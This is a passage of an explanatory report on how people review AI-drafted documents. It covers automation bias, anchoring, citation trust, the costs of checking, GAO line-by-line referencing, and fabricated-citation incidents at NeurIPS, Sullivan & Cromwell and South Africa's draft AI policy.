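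The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but reviewers appear to do better when they have the source in front of them or when the error is evident from the text alone.

### How seldom readers open the sources

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and recorded how often they clicked on a reference or held the cursor over it. Both rates were below 25% for every system, with ChatGPT the highest at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. This was a small preliminary study of 2025 systems, and professionals who have to sign a document may well check more.

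Researchers also admit to skipping checks. In the *GHOSTCITE* survey (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 41.5% of 94 respondents said they paste reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be worse. Reviewers may also feel that checking references is someone else's job, since 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for citation accuracy.

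This helps explain why reviewers missed fabricated citations in papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed 100 fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) counts 53 affected papers, about 1% of the total, although GPTZero's page gives 51 in one place.

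One fake reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. A reviewer who read those entries would probably have noticed, so likely nobody read them. The audit doesn't measure how often reviewers catch fake references, however, because it covered only accepted papers, and reviewers may have caught others in papers that the conference rejected.

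### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Psychologists first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, singles out a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

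| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested a similar effect with text from a language model. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that this group scored significantly lower, and Patel, in a healthcare newsletter, gives the averages as 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the other. The training did not prevent the effect, but the trial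 had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label. A reviewer might therefore be as inclined to trust a respected colleague's draft as an AI draft.

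Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But the physician was initially right and the AI wrong in only 48 of those decisions, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48, or 35%.

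The higher figure matters more for a checkpoint, which exists to catch the AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) calls for the same caution. In that trial, pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but an accurate AI gives pathologists few chances to be misled.

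### Fluent writing

People may also take fluent, confident prose as a sign that the content is accurate, because a clumsy sentence from a human writer often does signal a muddled thought. But a language model writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) similarly argues that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible.

The direct evidence that fluent prose makes reviewers miss errors is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors. But explanations add content as well as polish. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to show reviewers the same error in smooth and in awkward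 prose. Fluency also doesn't explain well why at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed a typo in the patient messages.

### The reassuring citation

A citation can make readers trust a statement even if they never open the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because sceptical people are more likely to check.

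In the dermatology experiment, the physicians did look at the sources, because Chanda and colleagues asked them to rate whether each one supported the AI's answer. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did.

These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so wrong answers that appeared to have support may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that opening the source does not protect a reviewer who misreads it. In the council's briefing, an official might open the breakfast trial, see a table of improvements at schools that served breakfast, and take it as support for the sentence on exam results without noticing that the table shows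 attendance.

Trusting citations is generally reasonable. The AI's answer was correct 92.9% of the time when most physicians saw support for it in the sources, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a citation that looks right but is wrong can mislead reviewers. Ansari found that 29 of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations had features such as a working link to an unrelated paper.

### Anchoring on the draft

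Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. Researchers often measure the influence of advice with the formula

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If an official expects a school breakfast to cost £1, reads £2 in the draft and settles on £1.50, w is 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

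In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Giving weight to the AI's estimate can be sensible, because combining two independent estimates often improves accuracy, and the experts' performance did improve overall. But the AI's estimates also led them to replace some correct estimates with wrong ones, at a rate of about 7%.

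Reviewers usually have no estimate of their own before reading a draft, so the draft's figure is their only starting point. Anchoring could therefore be stronger than in these experiments. This is an inference, and most of the measurements concern numbers rather than a document's wording or argument.

### Missing information

Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than false statements because there is no text to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafts. A lawyer can look up a fabricated case in a database, but has to redo the research to discover that a draft ignores a binding precedent.

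The argument is convincing, although Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Those physicians could use their medical knowledge to see that a reply should have mentioned an emergency. An official who knows little about school breakfasts would have no such knowledge to use if the draft left out the largest trial on the subject.

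A second AI model does not easily fill this gap. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of AI checker pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error in one of them. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the source, then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

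### Fatigue and time pressure

Reviewers who face a long queue may start to approve drafts by reflex, which people sometimes call approval fatigue. The worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured it directly in document review. Approval fatigue probably explains little of the physicians' poor results, because they had only 18 messages to read.

The evidence on time pressure is better, but mixed. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. When short of time, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes, but they did not abandon correct estimates more often. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less.

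Reviewers' workload is easier to document. Sixteen people on Xu's team took about a month to check 2,530 flagged references. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. The choice of AI system also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

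### When errors are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have documented it in visual search, where people look for an object in a picture. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the same problem among people who label data for AI systems, such as those who look for rare abnormal blood cells. When most answers are "no", people become more inclined to say "no", so they miss more of the real cases.

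Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve this, because if rarity makes everyone readier to say "no", their mistakes will tend to coincide.

Biro and colleagues suggested a related explanation for their results: the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. But 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, so errors were fairly common. In a report where 2% of the references are false, a reviewer might check dozens in a row without finding a false one. Researchers have yet to establish whether the effect applies to references as it does to pictures. If it does, reviewers would miss an even larger share of errors in ordinary work than in the simulation.

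### Why better drafts get less checking

A more accurate drafting model makes fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. A model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) implies that this could happen even if reviewers were perfectly rational.

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

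1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute of checking is less likely to turn anything up than the one before. The reviewer should stop when the expected benefit of another minute is worth less than the minute itself. If a released error costs c minutes to put right and an error caught in review costs R minutes, the best checking time is

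V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

When q is below q†, checking is not worthwhile at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, so q† is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Share of errors caught | Faulty drafts released per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
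| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

As the drafting model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the organisation saves more than 11 minutes of checking per draft but releases just as many errors. Readers get more accurate documents only if the error rate falls below 0.85% or the organisation lowers κ by making checking easier.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, but reviewers have to guess it, and a run of good drafts may make them too optimistic. If the true rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, they will spend 0.8 minutes checking each draft instead of 12.3 and release about 85 faulty drafts per 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

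Lijo tested how false confidence affected an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each financial brief. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used one AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

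Human reviewers could miss more errors as errors become rarer, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that because inspectors tend to miss rare targets, more accurate AI output can take more effort to verify. The remaining errors may also be subtler, as in the shift the Fifth Circuit described from fake cases to false quotations.

### When reviewers do well

Despite these problems, people often do better work with AI advice than without it. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers, nearly five times the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall.

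Randomised trials of AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment decisions have had more mixed results. *AI Consilium* summarises three. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In another, physicians with AI made better decisions but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in the last two trials, though they should have if they had reliably kept its good advice and rejected its bad advice.

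The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI when they were more experienced or more confident in their own unaided estimates. But pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an approved draft is not good evidence that the draft is sound.

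### From simulations to real work

Clinicians seem to accept far fewer AI drafts in practice than Biro's simulation might suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in three early hospital studies used 12% to 20% of the drafted replies, although use later rose to 36% in one of them. In that study, clinicians sent 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another hospital, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantially changed the rest. A busy clinician can ignore a poor draft and write a new reply, whereas the physicians in the simulation were specifically asked to review and edit the drafts.

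These figures do not show how many errors clinicians missed in the drafts they used. Hu and colleagues also review a study of hypothetical messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's content. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who had not. But a doctor could adopt one wrong diagnosis without making the notes as a whole look different. Automation bias has harmed real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

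Simulations could overstate or understate how many errors reviewers catch in practice. Participants may take less care because no patient or client will suffer, or more care because researchers are watching. They have no backlog of other work, but they lack a practising doctor's knowledge of the patient. Errors are usually much more common in simulations than in ordinary drafts, which probably makes them easier to catch. An organisation that has not tested its own reviewers would be unwise to assume that they catch more than about half of the errors in the drafts they review.

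## How a reviewer should check a draft

A review procedure first has to make sure that the reviewer looks at the draft's sources, because a reviewer can read a draft closely and still miss errors that are obvious from them. In Lijo's experiment on financial briefs, an AI reviewer could look up the source lines behind each figure. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the wrong figure, it corrected the error. The 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where it never looked at such a line. People may do less well even when they check a source, since the physicians in the dermatology experiment sometimes opened one and misread it.

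Skipping the lookup can lose more time than it saves. When Lijo led the AI reviewer to think errors were rarer than they were, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the errors it missed took an average of 135 minutes per draft to correct. These figures are based on times Lijo set in the prompt, including 600 minutes for each released error. Skipping the lookup would have saved time overall only if each released error took less than about 95 minutes to correct.

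### The procedure

1. Receive the draft with its claim record and the original request. If factual statements have no row in the record, return the draft before reading further. Otherwise the reviewer ends up doing the author's research.
2. Open each source independently of the draft. Search for the title in a library catalogue or on the publisher's site instead of following the draft's link or reading a copy that the model supplied. A fabricated citation can have a working link to an unrelated paper.
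3. Find the passage before rereading the claim. The claim record can help by giving a neutral question for each row, such as "What did the trial measure, and what changed?" The reviewer writes a one-line answer and only then looks at the draft's wording.
4. Compare quotations character by character. A program should do this, ignoring only differences such as curly quotation marks and words hyphenated at the end of a line. A person then reads the sentences on either side, because a quotation can be exact and still mislead if it stops just before a qualification.
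5. Record a verdict for each statement, with the passage that justifies it.
6. Stop the document if it meets a condition that the organisation set in advance.

The third step guards against anchoring. An official who reads the breakfast trial with the neutral question in mind will write "attendance", then notice the mismatch when they return to the draft.

The note should also record whom the finding covers. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, recount the history of a short 1980 letter that reported addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned the restriction to hospitals. A reviewer who checked only whether the letter called addiction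 rare would have accepted nearly all of these citations.

A reviewer can reasonably stop the whole document if a source proves to be fabricated, a quotation does not appear in its source, or the evidence contradicts a main conclusion. An organisation can also set a limit on ordinary mistakes, such as three corrections in the first 20 rows. At that point the reviewer should stop correcting and send the document back so that somebody can find out what went wrong in the drafting.

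### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When to use it | What to record | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The passage supports the statement as worded | The passage and page | The row becomes "verified" |
| Correct | The source is sound and the passage settles what the draft should say | The passage, the old wording and the new | Another person checks the new wording |
| Remove | The statement has no support and nothing depends on it | Where the reviewer looked | The author deletes the statement and rereads the text around it |
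| Return | The statement matters but needs better evidence, or the reviewer could not open the source | The question that remains | The author supplies evidence and the row goes through every check again |
| Stop | The document meets a stop condition | The condition and the evidence for it | The whole document halts until a named person decides |

Many review tools offer little more than an "approve" button, which is a weak safeguard. Clicking it takes the same effort whether or not the reviewer has opened any of the sources. One click approves hundreds of statements, so a reviewer who finds a small mistake near a deadline has to delay the whole document or let the mistake go. If an error is found later, nobody can tell whether the reviewer misjudged that statement or never checked it.

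Asking the reviewer for the passage that supports a statement makes it harder to approve the statement unread, but only if the reviewer has to find the passage. If the software has already filled it in, the reviewer can still accept the statement with one click. For the most important claims, the passage field should start empty.

### What to show the reviewer

A bare link leaves the reviewer to find the relevant passage. Readers seldom follow such links, as the recordings of undergraduates' clicks showed. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. The interviewees generally valued sources, but one said they would probably not check a link when in a rush. They tended to prefer designs that displayed excerpts from the source, because excerpts took less effort to check and showed exactly what the answer relied on.

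Placing an excerpt beside a claim makes the evidence easier to find but may not shorten the review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases in an interface that paired the text with charts. They found the information easily and changed about 8.3% of the content. Their reviews still took as long as before, because they were responsible for the whole report and had to verify all of it.

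*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations of an AI system's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. Showing a source passage beside a claim will usually meet that condition, since reading a paragraph is much quicker than searching a long report. But the software may choose a passage that seems to support the claim only when read out of context, so the display should include the surrounding text and a way to open the full source.

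Confidence indicators are less promising. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about house plants, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Depending on the group, the screenshot showed a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

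Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average on a five-point scale, and wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the rating by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, about as much as the answer being correct did. The researchers had attached high and low confidence to correct and wrong answers alike, so the indicators carried no information about accuracy, yet people still gave them some weight. The experiment measured impressions, not errors caught or time spent checking. Participants saw screenshots, so they could not open the sources.

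The interviews suggest a more serious problem for a checkpoint, which is that a high confidence score can lead a reviewer to skip the check. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A workflow can use confidence scores to decide which claims a person sees first, but it should probably hide the scores while that person judges the claims. Telling reviewers to ignore the scores may not be enough. Lijo cites research on AI code reviewers in which removing misleading information restored their ability to detect errors, but warning them about it did not.

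Designers can also make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. It cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions less than people who only saw explanations.

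*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing functions have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. However, three of them failed in a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing functions also slow people down by design, and the stricter versions improved decisions but were less pleasant to use.

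The neutral question in the procedure above is a forcing function, but these experiments support it only indirectly because they did not involve checking documents. If writing each answer takes half a minute, 50 claims add 25 minutes to a review and 1,000 add more than eight hours. It therefore makes sense to require a written answer only for claims that the document's conclusions depend on, and to show the passage beside the claim for the rest.

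### How US government auditors check every line

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long checked its reports line by line. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019) describes two stages. In "indexing", the team that wrote the report links every sentence to the evidence for it. In "referencing", an analyst who did not work on the report follows each link and approves or rejects the sentence.

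Under the government auditing standards in GAO's *Report Content*, the referencer is an experienced auditor, independent of the audit, who checks that the facts are correct, the evidence supports the findings, and the conclusions follow logically. The standards suggest referencing as one way to make a report accurate but do not require it. At GAO, referencing comes after supervisors and subject experts have reviewed the draft (GAO, 2025), so the referencer checks a nearly final text.

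The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax authority, uses the same method. TIGTA's *Operations Manual Chapter 300* (2022) sets out the details:

- The referencer puts a tick and initials beside each statement that the evidence supports, or writes a comment explaining the doubt.
- The audit manager has to answer every comment by changing the text, supplying more information or "passing" on the comment, and must justify every pass.
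- The comment stays on file even if the answer satisfies the referencer. If the two still disagree, a director decides and initials the decision.
- The referencer should not need to ask the authors anything, because the document and its evidence should stand alone.
- Before release, somebody references the last version again. This check may concentrate on the parts that changed, but it has to consider the whole document for consistency.

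TIGTA also expects referencers to look for overstatement. If auditors hand-picked the employees they tested, they can write that "some employees" do not understand the password rules, but not that "employees" do not. AI drafts often drop such qualifiers, as Takano found in an experiment with CVs.

Most of this carries over to an AI drafting workflow, with the claim record as the index. The division of powers between referencer and author is especially worth copying. The referencer can object but does not rewrite the report, and the author cannot ignore an objection. If reviewers in a small organisation make corrections themselves, somebody else should check the new wording so that reviewers don't approve their own work.

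The index is less trustworthy when a model produces it. GAO's analysts link their sentences to evidence they gathered for the report, but a model can write a sentence first and then search for a document that resembles it.

In a podcast from GAO (2025), its chief quality officer, Tim Bowling, said that the agency had not withdrawn a report in his 24 years in the post. That is a good record, but it doesn't show how many mistakes referencing catches, because lesser errors don't lead to withdrawal and several other reviews come before referencing. Referencing also takes a lot of staff time, which TIGTA tells its managers to plan for.

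### How many hours checking takes

Suppose again that a document has 1,000 references, of which 20 are false, and allow five minutes to check that each one exists and its details match. The time depends mainly on how many references the automatic checker flags:

| What the reviewer checks | References | Time | False references among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 83 hours | 20 |
| Flags from GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 487 | 41 hours | 19 |
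| Flags from the cascade, at its biomedical rates | About 205 | 17 hours | 19 or 20 |
| Flags from the cascade | 56 | Under 5 hours | 20 |
| Flags from the DOI lookup | 46 | Under 4 hours | 4 |

A full check would take one person more than two working weeks. Checking only what GPT-5.1 flags would take half that time, and checking only what the cascade flags would take less than a day.

Reading a source to see whether it supports a claim takes longer. In the earlier example of an automatic support check, 1,000 citations produced 187 flags. Reviewing those flags at 15 minutes each would take about 47 hours. An organisation with a good existence checker can therefore expect to spend most of its reviewing time checking whether sources support the claims.

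The same calculation shows why academic peer reviewers check so little. According to Fang and colleagues, the average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. At 15 minutes per source, a reviewer would need 20 hours to read the sources for one 2024 paper.

### Full checking or a sample

Peer reviewers choose a few citations to check. The 12 reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed gave citations lower priority than other parts of a paper, and they differed in which ones they checked. The researchers also examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences. Only ICLR encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and it did not specify which or how many. The six sets of guidelines offered little advice on what to do about a misleading citation.

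An organisation should settle these questions in writing, starting with what a sample is for. A random sample is a poor way to find errors. On average, a random 56 of the 1,000 references will include about one of the 20 false ones. The 56 references that the cascade flags take the same time to check and include nearly all of the false ones.

A random sample is better for estimating how many errors remain among unflagged references. Even if a sample of 50 contains no false references, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the rest are false. References chosen because they look suspicious cannot support such an estimate, and TIGTA does not let its auditors generalise from hand-picked samples.

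For most documents, a sensible rule is to run automatic checks on every reference and quotation, then have a person check every flagged item and every claim that the main conclusions depend on. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the remaining claims, and do a full check if even one source in that sample is fabricated.

Checking every item is better when a single error could do serious harm or the list is short. Confirming that all 40 authorities in a court filing exist takes a little over three hours at five minutes each. Reading them takes longer, but a lawyer who relies on a case ought to read it anyway.

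### When editing takes longer than writing

All this checking reduces the time that AI drafting saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, published in July 2026, reports that physicians may take longer to edit AI replies to patients than to write their own.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn an AI draft into the reply a clinician had written to the same message. The best models would reduce this editing by 25% to 26%. The study did not measure how long the editing took.

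That probably overstates the burden, because a clinician may be happy to send a good reply that differs from the one they would have written. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, editing fell by only 24%. Much of the difference between the AI drafts and the clinicians' replies may therefore reflect personal judgement.

Length was a large part of the problem. The highest-scoring commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of its own text matched their replies, so a reviewer would have to cut the rest. The drafts also left out questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet.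 The physician asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that polishing the draft's sentences would not have produced.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially only if the clinician edits less than 30% of the content, and that changing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch. If he is right, even the best models in the study were close to the point where a draft becomes a hindrance, although newer models may do better. Burdick also reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The team has not yet measured editing times.

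In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), computer logs from a New York health system suggest that AI drafts shortened the time to a reply by 6.76%. The 75 health professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so they had more text to review for no benefit. Checking whether anybody needs a document before generating it can avoid this waste.

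An organisation can find its own break-even point by timing a few documents written each way, including the checking. Until it has those figures, a reviewer who is rewriting more than about a third of a section should return it. A reviewer who carries on has in effect become the author, so somebody else has to review the result.

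## Why organisations release unverified material

An organisation can adopt a sound review procedure and still release a document that nobody has properly checked. On 9 April 2026 a leading American law firm filed a motion containing false citations, despite detailed rules meant to prevent this. The next day South Africa's government published a draft policy on AI that cited nonexistent sources. In both cases several people could have stopped the document from being released.

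### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, whose founder US prosecutors have charged over forced labour and investment fraud. The firm asked the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for emergency orders, some of them *ex parte*, meaning the judge decides without first hearing the other side. The judge then relies even more than usual on the filing being accurate.

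A week later, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented parties opposing the liquidators, pointed out errors in the citations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter dated 18 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* reprints most of it, including his account of the firm's safeguards:

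- Lawyers get access to AI tools only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracks who has completed them.
- The training tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and treats failure to verify as a breach of policy.
- The office manual requires lawyers to check every answer and citation from an AI program independently.
- The firm has separate policies for reviewing the citations in legal documents.

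Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies had not been followed and that the citation review had missed both the AI's errors and others that seemed to be human.

Reports differ on the number of errors. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* counts 42 inaccuracies in the motion. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion, several other filings and a couple of declarations. The second account fits Dietderich's letter better, which mentions clerical errors in other filings that the firm did not attribute to AI. Some corrections only changed the format of a citation, while others removed quotations that do not appear in the cited cases.

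| Who could have stopped the motion | How | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer who used AI | By looking up each citation, as the manual required | Who it was, which tool they used and how much of the text it wrote |
| Whoever reviewed the citations | By opening the cited cases | How long they had, what they opened and whether they knew about the AI |
| The partners in charge | By asking for a record of the checks | Whether such a record existed and how closely they read the motion |

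Above the Law estimates that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks in their effort to recover money for the victims.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its draft on 10 April for public comment. According to IOL News, Cabinet had approved it on 25 March and 1 April. Journalists then questioned some of the academic references, and at least 6 of the 67 were fictitious. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April.

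In a statement reproduced in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". He promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance". In Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026), he admits that the department failed to spot the false references and calls the episode "a major embarrassment".

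The department had people responsible for quality assurance, but Malatsi did not explain what they were supposed to check. He also did not identify the drafters, the AI tool or the point at which the false references entered. If the references were there by 25 March, Cabinet approved a document that contained them; if somebody added them later, the department lacked a check on the final text. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) adds that he gave no date for a new draft.

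One official could have looked up all 67 references in under six hours, at five minutes each. A random sample of 20 would have taken less than two hours and had an 89% chance of including at least one of the six.

Cabinet was unlikely to find the faulty references, because ministers decide whether they agree with a policy and can reasonably expect officials to have checked its references. The officials who worked on the content may not have needed the references much either. Fasken expects the policy's general direction to survive the withdrawal because it is based on a 2024 framework.

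Outsiders exposed the errors in both cases and in most of the others below. The public seldom hears about a document that a colleague stops before release, so these cases can help explain how internal review fails but not how often.

### A rule that nothing enforces

Sullivan & Cromwell enforced its training rule by withholding AI tools from anyone who had not finished the modules. Dietderich described no comparable barrier for citation checks, so a lawyer who had not looked up any citations could apparently still file the motion. The firm could show that its lawyers had been trained to verify citations, which is easier to track than whether they verified them.

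Surgery provides some evidence on the effect of making a check compulsory. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after a checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in different countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covers 101 hospitals that reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Their death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance.

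Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Alternatively, Ontario's hospitals may already have been safer, and the study, which compared three months before the change with three months after, may have been too short to detect a benefit. Either way, reports that people are following a rule are weak evidence that the rule works. A law firm that added a box marked "citations verified" to its filing form might also see no measurable benefit. It would do better to use software that blocks the filing until the claim record contains a supporting passage for each citation.

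### Deadlines

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief citing authorities that AI had invented. One was the local counsel, a lawyer based in the district who files documents with colleagues from elsewhere. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, he told the court he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and none on him.

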